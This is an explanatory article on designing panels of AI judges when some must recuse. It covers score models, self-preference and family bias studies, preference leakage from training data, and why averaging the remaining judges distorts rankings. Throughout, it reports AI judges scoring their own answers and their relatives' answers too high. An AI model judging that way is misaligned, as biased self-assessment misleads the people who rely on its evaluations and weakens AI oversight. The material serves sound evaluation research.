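# Designing AI judge panels when some judges must recuse

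## What does an AI judging panel measure, and what does recusal remove?

An AI judging panel is a group of AI models that score the answers of other AI models. Researchers and developers use panels to rank models on work that has no answer key, such as essays, advice or long conversations, when paying people to read every answer would cost too much. The models good enough to judge are often the ones people want ranked, or close relatives of them, and many judges score their relatives slightly too high. Courts and prize committees have long handled conflicts of interest through recusal. On an AI panel, a recusal rule set before scoring bars a judge from scoring particular contestants. But different contestants then face different judges, and a contestant can drop in the ranking because a generous judge was recused from scoring it. Statisticians developed methods for this problem in crop trials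 and food tasting, long before AI judging existed.

### From answers to a ranking

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models each write 35 questions and then answer all 420. Each model scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a written rubric that put correctness first. The answers were shown in random order and without names. The researchers ranked the models by the mean score each received from its eleven peers. The models also scored their own answers, but the researchers used those scores only for diagnosis, which left 55,440 peer scores for the ranking.

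Other panels are smaller and more lopsided. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to score 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on every line of a clinician's checklist, and the majority decided. A model's score was the weighted share of lines it satisfied. One judge, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was also a contestant and came last. The winner, Muse Spark 1.2, is also a Meta model. A second panel that shared no judges with the first produced almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.996), so the choice of judges seems to have mattered little there. Still, Maverick had a clear conflict of interest, which extended beyond its own score to the scores of its family, meaning models from the same developer or training lineage.

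In this example, four families, A to D, each have one model that both judges and competes. Every judge recuses from its own family. The scores below are invented.

| | Contestant A | Contestant B | Contestant C | Contestant D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | – | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Judge B | 7.5 | – | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Judge C | 6.5 | 7.0 | – | 5.5 |
| Judge D | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | – |

The eligibility table is this table with the scores removed and only the allowed cells marked. A judge from a fifth family with no candidates in the comparison would be a neutral judge, and every cell in its row would be marked.

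### The score model

One equation describes such a table. Write $y_{jcp}$ for the score that judge $j$ gives contestant $c$ for its answer to prompt $p$:

$$y_{jcp} = q_c + \ell_j + g_{jc} + e_{jcp}$$

Here $q_c$ is the contestant's quality, as this panel measures it. The leniency $\ell_j$ is how far the judge's scores lie above the panel average for the same answers, so the leniencies sum to zero and a strict judge's leniency is negative. The judge-by-contestant interaction $g_{jc}$ is how much the judge favors or disfavors that contestant after accounting for quality and leniency. The noise $e_{jcp}$ is variation specific to one prompt or one run.

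In the grid, the qualities are 7.0, 7.5, 6.5 and 6.0 for contestants A to D, and the leniencies are +1.0, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.0 for judges A to D. Interaction and noise are set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple. On a real panel, judge A might give contestant B a 9 on some prompt, made up of 7.5 for quality, 1.0 for leniency, 0.3 for interaction because judge A favors B's style, and 0.2 for noise.

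Own-family bias is the interaction term on the diagonal, where a judge scores a contestant from its own family. By convention, the interactions between unrelated judges and contestants average to zero in every row and column, so the diagonal term measures credit beyond what an unrelated pair would show. If judge A scored contestant A, it might give 7.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 8.6, where 1.0 is the judge's leniency and 0.6 is its bias. Recusal deletes the whole cell, so it removes the leniency along with the bias. Contestant A loses the most lenient judge while its three rivals keep it, which makes the recused average (the plain mean over eligible judges) unfair to A.

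AI judges can differ more in leniency than the top contestants differ in score. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with answers scored from 1 to 10. Averaging their table by judge puts Gemini 3 Flash 0.77 points above the panel mean and GPT-5.2 0.66 below it, a spread of about 1.4 points, while the top three contestants lie within 0.14 points of each other. A judge's leniency can also change with the task. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support, the same Gemini judge gave scores below the panel average. For essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports judge severity (leniency with the sign reversed) spanning 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

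The equation makes the simplifying assumption that a one-point difference means the same thing anywhere on the scale. In practice, a judge that already gives 9.9 has almost no room to be more generous. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a related model, the many-facet Rasch model, which adds up ability, item difficulty and judge severity on a log-odds scale to predict the chance of each mark. Both models use the same logic to compare contestants across unequal judges.

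### The older vocabulary

Most of the statistics for incomplete tables comes from people who grew wheat or tasted food, and their terms carry over.

| AI panel | Crop trial | Tasting panel |
|---|---|---|
| contestant | treatment, such as a wheat variety | sample |
| judge | block, such as a strip of ground | assessor |
| leniency | fertility of the strip | habit of scoring high or low |
| score | yield of one plot | rating of one sample |
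| recusal | variety left out of a strip | sample withheld from an assessor |

A block is a set of scores that share a source of variation, here the scores from one judge. Agronomists and tasting scientists learned to work with incomplete blocks, which leave out some contestants, because a strip of ground may be too short for every variety and an assessor's palate tires. In a balanced incomplete block design, no block holds every contestant, but every pair of contestants appears together in the same number of blocks. The four-by-four grid meets this definition because any two contestants have exactly two judges in common. Real panels are rarely balanced, because one developer may enter five models and another none. An agronomist can also choose where the gaps fall, whereas recusal places them wherever there are conflicts.

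### Confounding

Statisticians call two effects confounded when they always occur together, because the data can't separate them. Suppose the budget covered only two cells of the grid, judge A on contestant B (8.5) and judge D on contestant A (6.0). In the invented numbers, 0.5 of the 2.5-point gap comes from quality and 2.0 from leniency, but the scores would be the same if the judges were equally lenient and contestant B were 2.5 points better.

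The same trap catches the obvious test for favouritism, which compares a model's score for itself with the scores its peers give it. With $n$ judges, the gap comes out on average as

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,\ell_j + g_{jj}$$

so it mixes leniency with own-family bias. For judge A in the grid it would be 1.93 points, of which only 0.6 is favouritism. Margalit and colleagues say as much about their own self–peer gaps and treat them as descriptive. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing at the level of a magistrate, has four judges that also compete, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave itself 0.62 more than the other three gave it. *Magis-Bench* attributes the gap to general leniency, because that judge gave the top score to 19 of the 23 contestants. This is the right place to look, since a judge's scores for other models are what reveal its leniency. It doesn't settle how much of the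 0.62 would survive the subtraction.

Differences in answer quality can also distort a measure of own-family bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families pick the better of two answers. They first measured how much more support each judge gave its own family than it gave the others. Qwen scored 0.160 and Yi scored −0.004, but the gap reflected answer quality, since Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge and from the other three judges, Qwen and Yi showed the same own-family lift, 0.076.

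Their judges had to award one win per comparison, so none could be lenient overall. Scores on a 1 to 10 scale also reflect each judge's leniency, so both corrections are necessary. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) makes them for eleven models that answer questions about images. From each cell of the full eleven-by-eleven table, it subtracts the contestant's mean and the judge's mean, then adds back the grand mean. The remainders are positive in all eleven diagonal cells, where each model scores itself. This calculation needs those self-scores, so a panel that recuses from the start protects its ranking but can't use the same table to check whether its judges were biased. Collecting the conflicted scores but leaving them out of the ranking, as in *Agents-as-Peers*, allows a panel to do both.

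Recusal also confounds bias against a relative's rivals with general strictness. A recused judge can't score its own relative, but it still scores the rivals, and marking them down helps the relative just as much. If it marks them all down equally, its row of scores looks exactly like that of an unbiased but strict judge. This doesn't matter once an analysis estimates and removes each judge's leniency, because both kinds of judge get the same correction. That correction doesn't remove bias against one particular rival, which is an interaction between the judge and that rival.

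### Why more prompts do not help

Adding prompts, the usual response to a shaky ranking, reduces noise but not the judges' biases. Averaging one cell over $P$ independent prompts reduces the noise variance from $\sigma_e^2$ to $\sigma_e^2/P$. If the noise on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a hundred prompts bring it down to 0.15 and ten thousand to 0.015. In both cases, Judge A still scores a full point too high and still favors B's style.

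How much a judge's leniency distorts the ranking depends on who scores whom. Generalizability theory, the branch of measurement theory that splits score variation by source, separates relative error from absolute error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that relative error contains the components that change the rank order, and absolute error adds those that shift all scores up or down. When every judge scores every contestant, leniency adds only to absolute error, because a generous judge raises everyone's score. But if that judge recuses from scoring contestant A, only B, C and D get the higher scores. Leniency can then change the ranking, and adding prompts only makes the wrong order look more certain.

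Interaction reorders contestants even in a complete table. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out the consequence for sample size. In the symbols used here, with one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability (the share of variation in the measured scores that reflects real differences between contestants) climbs no higher than

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_g^2$ that of the interaction. The number of prompts appears nowhere in it. For MT-Bench questions under a generic 0 to 5 rubric, with six current judges as the pool, the ceiling was 0.798. A single judge could therefore never reach the conventional 0.8, while five judges got there with thirty prompts, each scored three times.

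Zhu and colleagues found the same thing in a ranking. They had one randomly chosen judge score everything on MT-Bench and checked how often its winner differed from the full panel's. The winners differed 49% to 51% of the time, whether each prompt got five judge calls or fifty. The researchers attribute this disagreement to the judge's own offset, but they estimate that offset separately for each contestant, so it includes interaction as well as leniency. The interaction must cause the disagreement, because leniency adds the same constant to every contestant's score and cannot change who wins.

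Much of this depends on asking judges for marks. In a small experiment with eleven contestants, Anand instead asked judges which of two answers was better. The interaction almost vanished, and the one-judge ceiling rose to 0.986. But a contestant won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Switching to pairwise judging removes leniency but not the case for recusal, because Awuni and colleagues measured their family lifts in pairwise votes.

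### The target of estimation

The final numbers should estimate $q_A - q_B$, the difference between two contestants as the same fixed panel would score them without own-family bias. In the grid, this is 7.0 − 7.5 = −0.5. It is the gap that would appear if judge A could score contestant A as it scores contestants from other families. The empty cell would then hold 8.0, which is the value an analysis has to reconstruct.

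Zhu and colleagues try to measure nearly the same quantity, the average score the whole panel would give without random noise, but their average includes each model's score for itself. If every contestant had one relative on the panel and every judge were equally biased, the extra points judges give their relatives would cancel when one contestant's score is subtracted from another's. They would not cancel in *DistressBench*, because its contestants come from ten developers and its judges from three.

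A quality score has a definite meaning only if the panel is fixed and named, because the score measures quality according to those judges. When Anand widened the pool of judges from six to nine by adding a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate, the one-judge ceiling on MT-Bench fell from 0.798 to 0.600, even though the contestants' answers were unchanged.

The panel may also be wrong as a whole. Any error that all the judges share is part of $q_c$, so neither recusal nor a correction for leniency removes it, and within the panel it looks like agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families a task with 100 human labels per item. The judges' mistakes overlapped so much that the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99%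 predicted for independent votes. The gap between agreement and correctness can be wider on matters of taste. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with human raters on answers in Indian languages. The judges agreed with one another about whether the language was acceptable as well as the humans did among themselves (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between judges and humans was only 0.207. Most of that shortfall disappeared where the rubric had checkable requirements.

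Only outside evidence can really test a panel's scores, and sometimes it supports them. In *Agents-as-Peers*, peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, compared with 0.538 for the models' scores of themselves. But panel designers should not assume that judges from different developers make independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different developers correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

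## Which judges should recuse from which models?

Before scoring starts, the designers of a panel decide, for each cell of the eligibility table, whether the link between judge and contestant is close enough to distort the score. The link is closest when a model scores its own answers. It is weaker when the contestant was trained on text that the judge wrote, weaker again when the two belong to the same model family, and weakest when they have no known tie but happen to behave alike. The measured bias tends to shrink in roughly that order, but it varies a lot between judges and tasks, and some of what researchers have measured is not bias.

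### The judge's own answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right, because that answer may be the best one. Any test for self-preference therefore needs a separate measure of answer quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a judge's score for its own answer exceeds a gold judgment, an outside verdict that stands in for true quality. This controls for quality but not for the judge's leniency. For tasks with checkable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates deserved self-preference, where the judge's answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it isn't. The harmful kind persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

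For open-ended work, researchers can compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions nearer the top than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges showed this bias. Leniency can't explain the gap, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 positions. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

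*Magis-Bench* found much less self-preference. Its four judges scored themselves an average of 0.09 points higher than their peers scored them, on a scale of 0 to 10. The individual gaps ranged from −0.29 for Claude 4.5 Opus to +0.62 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but differences in the judges' leniency cancel out across the panel, so they don't affect the average.

*Magis-Bench*'s published scores also allow a correction for each judge's general leniency or harshness. Fourteen of its 23 contestants come from developers with no judge on the panel. Gemini 3 Pro scored those fourteen 0.51 points higher than the other three judges did, which leaves only 0.11 of its 0.62-point gap as favoritism. Claude scored them 0.45 points lower than the other judges did. It also scored itself lower than they did, but was still 0.15 points more generous to itself than to unrelated models. The same subtraction gives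 0.10 for GPT-5.1 and −0.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two differences may explain why the medical study found more. The *Magis-Bench* judges worked from official examiners' rubrics that list what earns each point, while the medical judges ranked answers by overall clinical judgment. Ranking also magnifies small gaps in quality, since a tenth of a point can move an answer a whole position when eight answers are nearly equal.

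A third explanation for apparent self-preference is that the judge doesn't know the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, studied judges that had answered badly and then had to choose between their own answer and a better one. They repeated each choice with the judge's answer swapped for another model's equally poor answer, and counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave 32.9% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 4.7 points more to other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline set by other models' answers. What remained was concentrated in particular judges. Qwen 2.5 72B still favored its own wrong answers by 20 points on the same problems, and larger models generally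 kept more of their bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of nearly equal quality from 20 models and also found that more capable judges were often more biased.

In a comparison between judges, uncertainty can also look like favoritism. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad gives everyone similar scores, which helps the weakest contestants and hurts the strongest. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, models gained 2.6 points on average from scoring themselves, but the weakest model gained 12.9. Some of that larger gain probably came from uncertainty rather than favoritism. Uncertainty can't explain the medical study's results, because it would have moved the strongest models' own answers down the ranking, and all eight judges moved theirs up.

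So a good judge with a detailed rubric may typically show little self-preference. Recusing judges from their own models is still easy to justify, because each judge skips only one model.

### Models trained on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether the stronger model, as a judge, then favors its student. They started from two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and trained separate copies on answers to 30,000 prompts from each of three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The teachers then judged the students against one another on two sets of open-ended questions. For two students $A$ and $B$ with different teachers, the preference leakage score is

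$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A - \bar w_A}{\bar w_A} + \frac{w_B - \bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

where $w_A$ is the win rate that student $A$ gets from its own teacher and $\bar w_A$ is the mean of the win rates it gets from the two teachers. If the students are otherwise evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student 61.8% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 38.2%.

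Scores ranged from 16.4% to 27.9% whenever Gemini was one of the two teachers. When the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, scores were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), so being a student's teacher doesn't always bias a judge. Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Who wrote the contestant's training data | Preference leakage score |
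|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A relative of the judge from the same series | 8.9% |
| A relative of the judge from a different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge taught a model that then taught the student being judged, and the judge's bias toward that student was almost undiminished. All five rows come from Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the Mistral pairing with the strongest effect, so they are a better guide to which links matter than to how large the bias will be on another panel.

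Two further results make this conflict hard to police. Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. The judges also couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, though a small trained classifier told the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up their teachers' style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove that style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Training students on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, rather than on its text, also led to less leakage, with a score of 5.2%.

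A judge can have this conflict even if it belongs to a different model family from the contestants. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to coach dental hygiene students, using only examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. They marked one of their five judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as conflicted solely because of this training data.

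They then tested for bias by comparing Claude's scores with those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. If Claude's favoritism grew with the amount of Claude-written text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's for both contestants. No metric showed this rise for both. This is fairly weak evidence that Claude was fair, because Claude had written all the fine-tuning text at every size, and a bias that had already reached its full size at 1,000 examples would not have grown.

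Recusing Claude from judging both contestants would also not have improved the comparison between them, since an equal bonus to each cancels out. A training-data conflict calls for recusal when it affects some contestants and not others.

### Models from the same family

The most careful measurement of family bias is in *Who Judges Matters*. Awuni and colleagues used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared all six possible pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. No model judged its own answers, so any favoritism in the results is toward other models in the judge's family.

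Write $P_{jc}$ for the average share of wins that judge $j$ gives family $c$. Pairwise votes contain no leniency, so

$$P_{jc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + q_c + g_{jc}$$

Here the qualities sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero along every row and column, own-family cells included. The obvious test for bias stays within one judge's row and compares its support for its own family, $f$, with its support for the other three:

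$$P_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P_{fc} = \frac{4}{3}\,(q_f + g_{ff})$$

The quality term $q_f$ survives, which is why the Qwen judge looked biased and the Yi judge looked fair. The better test stays with one contestant and compares judges:

$$P_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P_{jf} = \frac{4}{3}\,g_{ff}$$

Here quality cancels, and the results of Awuni and colleagues show how much this matters.

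| Family | Support from own judge | Mean support from other judges | Gap along the judge's row (points) | Gap between judges on one contestant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 16 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0 | 7.6 |

The gaps along the row correlate at 0.95 with the families' ability, estimated from their wins. The four gaps between judges correlate at −0.24 with ability. All four are positive, with an average lift of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard, although the two percentages measure different things.

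The lift held up when the researchers added independent human verdicts to the analysis, and it was positive in all 72 alternative versions. Its size was less stable, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. The treatment of ties also dilutes it, because the judges reversed themselves on 55.4% of pairs. Of the four family results, only Yi's is open to the objection about uncertain judges. A judge that chose at random would give every family a support of 0.5, which for Yi would look like a lift of 7.9 points, about what the Yi judge showed. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma judges each gave their own family clearly more than half of the wins, so random choice can't account for their lifts.

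*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with human ratings. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three trained annotators rated each answer on the same scales. A regression then estimated how much higher each judge scored its own answers and those of other models in its family, after adjusting for the human rating and the judge's leniency. Claude and GPT judges favored other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mostly on faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small, but so were the differences between good models. A gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the size of the self-preference.

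Results from other studies also differ on which families are biased. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same comparison between judges as Awuni and colleagues, and its Qwen judge supported the Qwen family 2.8 points less than the other judges did. In the dental study, neither the Qwen judge nor the Granite judge clearly favored its relative compared with a neutral Gemma judge. On *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling second of nine, while both other judges ranked that model fourth. *Magis-Bench* has eight pairings in which a judge scores a sibling. After each judge's leniency toward the fourteen unrelated contestants is subtracted, the values for these pairings range from −0.37 to +0.31 and average 0.03.

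A judge's consistent bias toward its own model family may not change the ranking. In *Re-Search* (2026), a test of how well models question one another about research ideas, each judge rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.4 still came first under every judge, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last. *AlienBench* (2026) measures structural novelty in model outputs. For each of four models, it removed the judge from the same provider and found no sign of bias in the ranks, but it notes that this check misses any bias too small to change a rank.

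Removing a lenient judge tends to lower every contestant's score, so a drop in one contestant's score doesn't prove that the judge favored it. *DistressBench* examined the 11 of its 25 contestants that shared a developer with a judge. For each one, it compared the change in score after removing that judge with the change that the same removal would cause for an unrelated model. No contestant had gained materially from sharing a developer with a judge. For the winner, Muse Spark 1.2, the two changes differed by only 0.007 on a scale of 0 to 1.

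These results support family recusal as a default when the contest is close and no one has measured the judges on the task, but they don't justify assuming that every judge favors its relatives by some standard amount.

### Models that behave alike

Familiarity may explain why family matters. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, as text from other families. Controlling for this familiarity shrank the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity is the cause, but it suggests that a judge might also favor a model from another family whose answers resemble its own.

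Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this directly. They measured similarity by how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are right equally often. The correction is needed because two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on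 the judge. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Some of this may come from shared factual errors rather than shared taste. A judge that makes the same factual error as a contestant will mark the contestant's mistake as correct. An answer key or a detailed rubric should help.

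Similarity between judge and contestant is a poor basis for recusal because it is a matter of degree, so any cutoff would be arbitrary. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a strict cutoff would tend to bar the best judges from judging the best contestants. Similarity is more useful when choosing the panel, as a reason to prefer judges whose errors differ.

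### Filling in the table

Designers can start by identifying who developed each model, which base model it was built on, and which other models generated its training data. They then bar each judge from scoring itself, contestants known to have been trained on its text, and, by default, its family. A pilot can justify exceptions. If the judges score every contestant in the pilot, including their relatives, the designers can compare how generously each judge scores its family and unrelated contestants, as in the *Magis-Bench* calculation above. The pilot has to be large enough to detect a bias that would matter. DeShong and colleagues warn that their screen could have missed real differences because it used 200 responses per contestant and many scores were near the maximum.

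Wider rules remove more bias and empty more cells. *Magis-Bench* has 4 judges and 23 contestants, which makes 92 cells.

| Judges recuse from | Empty cells | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 4 | 3 for each contestant that is also a judge, 4 for the rest |
| Their whole family | 12 | 2 for the three Gemini models, 3 for the Claude and GPT models, 4 for the rest |

A family rule would remove half of the Gemini models' judges, the two most lenient ones. Because the biases on that panel are small, the narrower rule looks better there. A family rule also leaves more empty cells, which makes comparisons between contestants less precise and, in bad cases, impossible.

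*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes work, recommends a judge from a different family that is at least as capable as the model it scores. If the model being scored is the strongest available, no judge can meet both conditions. The framework accepts that teams will sometimes break either condition, most often because of cost or availability.

The hardest cells of the eligibility table to fill in are those where nobody outside the developer knows whether the judge and contestant are related. Most developers don't disclose their training data, and Li and colleagues found few publicly documented pairs of teacher and student. A contestant from an apparently unrelated company may have been trained on a judge's text, and the judge will not detect the connection. Designers can mark such cells as unknown, let the judge score them, and check whether the ranking changes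 without those scores. An unusually high score in one of these cells may come from a hidden link or from a harmless preference for that contestant's style. Deleting the score because it is high would make the missing data depend on the results, which a rule fixed in advance is meant to prevent. Designers can still take the suspicion into account when they draw up the eligibility table for the next round.

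## Why is averaging the remaining judges unfair?

Ranking contestants by recused average is unfair because each contestant's average leaves out a different judge, and judges differ in leniency. Margalit and colleagues ranked their twelve models this way.

### The size of the bias

Suppose $K$ models judge one another and each recuses only from its own answers. With enough prompts the noise averages out, and contestant $i$'s recused average is

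$$\bar y_i = q_i + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \ell_j + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_{ji}$$

The last term is zero, because interactions between unrelated judges and contestants average to zero. The leniencies of all $K$ judges also sum to zero, so without judge $i$ the others must sum to $-\ell_i$. That leaves

$$\bar y_i = q_i - \frac{\ell_i}{K-1}$$

Averaging the remaining judges puts a model at a disadvantage if its own judge is lenient, because the other models still receive that judge's high scores. A model with a strict judge gains an advantage, since its average leaves out a low score that the other models' averages include. Recusal removes own-family bias but introduces this error as a side effect.

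In the invented four-by-four grid, contestant A has a quality of 7.0, and its own judge, which recuses, is one point lenient. The other three judges' scores average (7.5 + 6.5 + 6.0)/3 = 6.67, which is 7.0 − 1.0/3. Contestant C has a quality of 6.5, and its own judge is half a point strict. With that judge recused, C's average is also 6.67, so A loses its half-point lead.

For any two contestants, the measured gap is

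$$\bar y_i - \bar y_k = (q_i - q_k) - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_k}{K-1}$$

so the better contestant comes out behind whenever the difference in leniency between the two judges, divided by $K-1$, is larger than the difference in quality.

### A published table with the diagonal removed

The MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues include each model's score for itself, so they can show what recusal would have done. These self-scores are in bold. The leniency column and the bottom two rows are computed from the published scores.

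| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **9.88** | 9.71 | 9.62 | 8.58 | 7.16 | +0.77 |
| GPT | 8.20 | **8.67** | 7.91 | 6.90 | 6.09 | −0.66 |
| Claude | 8.68 | 8.49 | **8.52** | 7.26 | 5.99 | −0.43 |
| Llama | 8.98 | 8.81 | 9.06 | **8.71** | 8.39 | +0.57 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 7.91 | 7.96 | 7.87 | **8.02** | −0.26 |
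| Mean of all five judges | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 7.86 | 7.13 | |
| Recused average | 8.47 | 8.73 | 8.64 | 7.65 | 6.91 | |

Gemini's recused average is (8.20 + 8.68 + 8.98 + 8.02)/4 = 8.47, and GPT's is (9.71 + 8.49 + 8.81 + 7.91)/4 = 8.73. Gemini falls from first place to third. The judge recused from scoring Gemini is the most lenient on the panel, and it still gives GPT 9.71 and Claude 9.62.

Some of Gemini's drop is fair, because its judge scored it 0.35 points higher than the judge's leniency and Gemini's overall mean would predict, and recusal is meant to remove that kind of excess. The change in each contestant's average is a quarter of the sum of its judge's leniency and the corresponding excess.

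| Contestant | From lost leniency | From lost excess | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| GPT | +0.17 | −0.15 | +0.01 |
| Claude | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Llama | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Qwen | +0.06 | −0.29 | −0.22 |

GPT's judge gave itself a larger excess than Gemini's judge did, so removing only the excess would have widened Gemini's lead over GPT from 0.03 to about 0.10. But recusal also removed the judges' leniency, which left Gemini 0.26 behind GPT. An incomplete block analysis estimates leniency from the twenty remaining cells and removes it, which puts Gemini back in first place. Small mismatches in the figures are due to rounding.

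The Qwen judge is slightly strict, so Qwen should have gained a little from recusal, but it lost 0.22 points. The judge scored every contestant between 7.87 and 8.02, so much of its excess may reflect uncertainty rather than favoritism.

The complete table doesn't establish that Gemini is the best of the five. Its lead of 0.03 over GPT is close to a tie, because the choice of questions alone gives Gemini's mean a standard error of about 0.07 and GPT's about 0.09, although they share part of that error because they answered the same questions. Averaging only the judges left after recusal makes this near tie look like a clear win for GPT.

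The same calculation can be harmless when the gaps between contestants are wider. On MindEval, which uses a scale of 1 to 5, the leniencies of the same five judges span about a full point, yet deleting the diagonal leaves the order unchanged. Llama loses 0.22 points because its own judge is the only very lenient one, but it keeps its rank because it was 0.45 behind third place and 0.92 ahead of last.

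### More prompts, more judges

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the bias, because the bias formula doesn't include the number of prompts. Suppose one contestant is 0.1 points better than another, recusal shifts the gap by 0.3 points against the better one, and the gap on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1.5. The worse contestant then comes out ahead 72% of the time with 20 prompts, 91% of the time with 100, and practically always with 1,000.

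Adding judges helps, because the lost leniency is divided by $K-1$. A judge that is one point too lenient puts its own model at a disadvantage of 0.50 points on a panel of three, 0.25 on a panel of five and 0.09 on a panel of twelve. The ranking by Margalit and colleagues is therefore fairly well protected, though 0.09 points could still swap two nearly tied models.

The results show a trace of the problem. Across the twelve models, the more generous judges tended to receive lower peer scores, with a correlation of −0.685. Some of this correlation follows from excluding each judge's scores of its own model. A generous judge's model doesn't get that judge's high scores in its average. A strong model's judge never scores its own strong answers, so its average score is lower and it looks stricter than it is. If quality and leniency were unrelated and varied equally, these two effects alone would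 produce a correlation of about −0.18. The rest needs another explanation, and twelve models are too few to say much about what it is.

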